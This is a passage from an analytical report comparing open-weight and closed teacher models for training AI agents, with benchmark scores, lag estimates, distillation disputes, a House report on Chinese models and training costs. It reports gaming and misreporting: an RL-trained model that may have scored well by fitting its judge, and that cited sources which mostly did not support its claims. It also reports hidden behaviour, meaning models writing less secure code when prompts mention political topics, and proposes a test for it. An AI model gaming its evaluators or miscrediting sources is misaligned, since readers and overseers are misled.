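| After reinforcement learning | 48.48 | 31.99 | 26.01 |
| GPT-5 with search | 46.77 | 32.25 | 12.21 |

The trained model scored higher than GPT-5 on this measure and came close to the 48.88 of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research. But the judge used in training scored reports for comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, the same four qualities the benchmark measures. The gain may therefore partly reflect training to score well with this kind of judge. The reward did not check whether sources supported the claims they were cited for, and more than two thirds of the final model's citations did not.

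Yao and colleagues say the method doesn't rely on proprietary models, but they don't name the models that produced the trajectories, and they tested their report-writing workflow with GPT-5. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what open teachers can do alone.

The table shows how the three alternatives affect the four concerns, assuming the developer runs everything locally and uses no closed model to write tasks or grade runs.

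| Concern | Open-weight teacher | Student's own successful runs | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Removes exposure to a provider; leaves the risk of memorised data from the teacher | Removes exposure to a provider; leaves personal data from the tasks | Removes exposure to a provider; leaves personal data from the tasks |
| Opacity | Reduces it; the training data usually stays hidden | Reduces it; the student's original training data usually stays hidden | Reduces it; the student's original training data usually stays hidden |
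| Dependency | Removes the risk of withdrawal; leaves the need for large hardware | Removes the need for a teacher; progress depends on the student's own ability | Removes the need for a teacher; requires tasks with reliable tests |
| Licensing | Reduces it to the teacher's and student's licences, plus any doubt about the teacher's origin | Reduces it to the student's licence and origin | Reduces it to the student's licence and origin |

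### How far open models trail

Open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by roughly three to six months in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate from outside data is similar. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks they can complete. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places in a leading independent ranking and open models the next four. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's business.

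A lag of a few months hardly matters for most training jobs. Yang and colleagues' best teacher solved only 39.3% of the test tasks, yet that was nearly twice as many as its best student in the comparison solved. The lag matters more to someone who needs successful runs on tasks that only the newest closed models can solve.

### Open teachers with a disputed past

American agencies accuse the companies behind most of the open teachers in these experiments of unauthorised distillation. The September advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. If the accusation against Moonshot is right, a student trained on the outputs of its Kimi K2.5 may be learning indirectly from Claude.

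China's foreign ministry (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*) and commerce ministry (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*) both reject the accusation. Neither their denials nor the evidence the agencies have published is enough to settle whether it is true.

The legal risk for someone who downloads the model is probably small, for the same reasons as with a downloaded dataset. But an open licence can't guarantee that the maker obtained its training data lawfully, so a cautious buyer may still ask about the teacher's origin. Switching to a Western model doesn't necessarily help, because the Nemotron and OLMo models are also partly distilled.

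In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks". He would call the hacking and use of false identities jailbreaking or abuse, because distillation is a standard technique. He worries that hasty new rules will make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use, which would mainly hurt Western academics and small companies. He also passes on the investor Kevin Xu's argument, which is hard to test, that distillation may keep Chinese laboratories behind because companies that rely on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

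### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings of an inquiry that had begun in April.

In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it and sell it under another name. They also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements,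 and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the main examples. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only after an outside developer recognised the base model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months.

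Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says the chairs found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. In the latest independent ranking the chairs had reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Some of the committees' own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. They accept that user data is much less likely to reach China if the models run on American servers. DoorDash's six months applied to one model inside a larger system, and the company said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker changes the terms for later versions. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who dismissed the inquiry in August as politically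 driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. The warning about costs is plausible regardless of its source.

A company that uses a Chinese model only as a teacher depends on it even less, because the finished student doesn't need it. Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern. Bot Mutiny notes that the committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A student could learn this behaviour from trajectories that look normal. A developer can test any teacher for it by giving the model the same coding task with and without the sensitive words. If the results differ, the developer can also examine the weights of an open teacher, but not those of a closed one, so the risk is a reason to check open teachers carefully rather than to prefer closed ones.

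The chairs' recommendations could affect teachers too. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. A government contractor would need to know whether that list had to include a teacher whose weights are not in the product. Amazon's Ergo would avoid this question but add about three months of lag.

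### What one training job costs

The earlier example of 2,000 runs with 30 requests each allows a rough price comparison. The agent sends about 1.4 billion tokens. If the model writes a third of each turn's 1,500 tokens, it writes 30 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 launched at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, with a 90% discount for rereading text the service has recently stored. DeepSeek's own service launched V3.2 at $0.28 per million tokens read and $0.42 per million written, with a similar discount.

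The table's figure for the developer's own hardware is based on renting graphics processors at $3 an hour each. DeepSeek-V3.2 needs a server with about eight of them. If the server generates 1,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous runs, generating the text takes a little over eight hours, so a day should leave enough time for reading and waiting for tools.

| Source of the training material | Calculation | Approximate cost |
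|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no discount | 1.4 billion tokens read, 30 million written | $7,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with the discount | The same, mostly rereading | $2,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 through DeepSeek's service | The same, mostly rereading | $75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on a rented server | 8 processors for 1 day | $580 |
| A 32-billion student's own attempts | 8 attempts per task, 2 processors for about 3 days | $400 |
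| Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSWE | 64 processors for 6 days | $28,000 |

Fine-tuning the student on the finished runs costs little in comparison. Three passes over 90 million tokens with a 32-billion-weight student take about 36 processor-hours under good conditions, which costs a little over $100.

DeepSeek's own service is by far the cheapest way to use a strong teacher, but it sends everything the agent reads to a company in China. Running the same model on a rented server costs about $500 more and keeps the data away from DeepSeek, though the cloud company still owns the machine. A hospital that wants to keep its records in its own building would have to buy a server, probably for around $300,000. If each job would otherwise cost $2,000 with Claude, the hospital would have to run about 150 jobs to recover the price, before paying for electricity and staff. It could instead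 buy a single processor and use a smaller teacher such as Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Longer tasks change the comparison because the cost of a closed model grows quickly with the length of the run. On Aggarwal and colleagues' hardest tasks, with a limit of 2,000 steps, GPT-5.4 cost about $18 per attempt and succeeded 27.5% of the time, or about $65 per success. Gemini 3 Flash cost $16 per attempt but succeeded only 11.5% of the time, or about $139 per success. At those rates, 2,000 successful runs would cost $130,000 with GPT-5.4 and $280,000 with Gemini, the latter nearly the price of the hospital's server.
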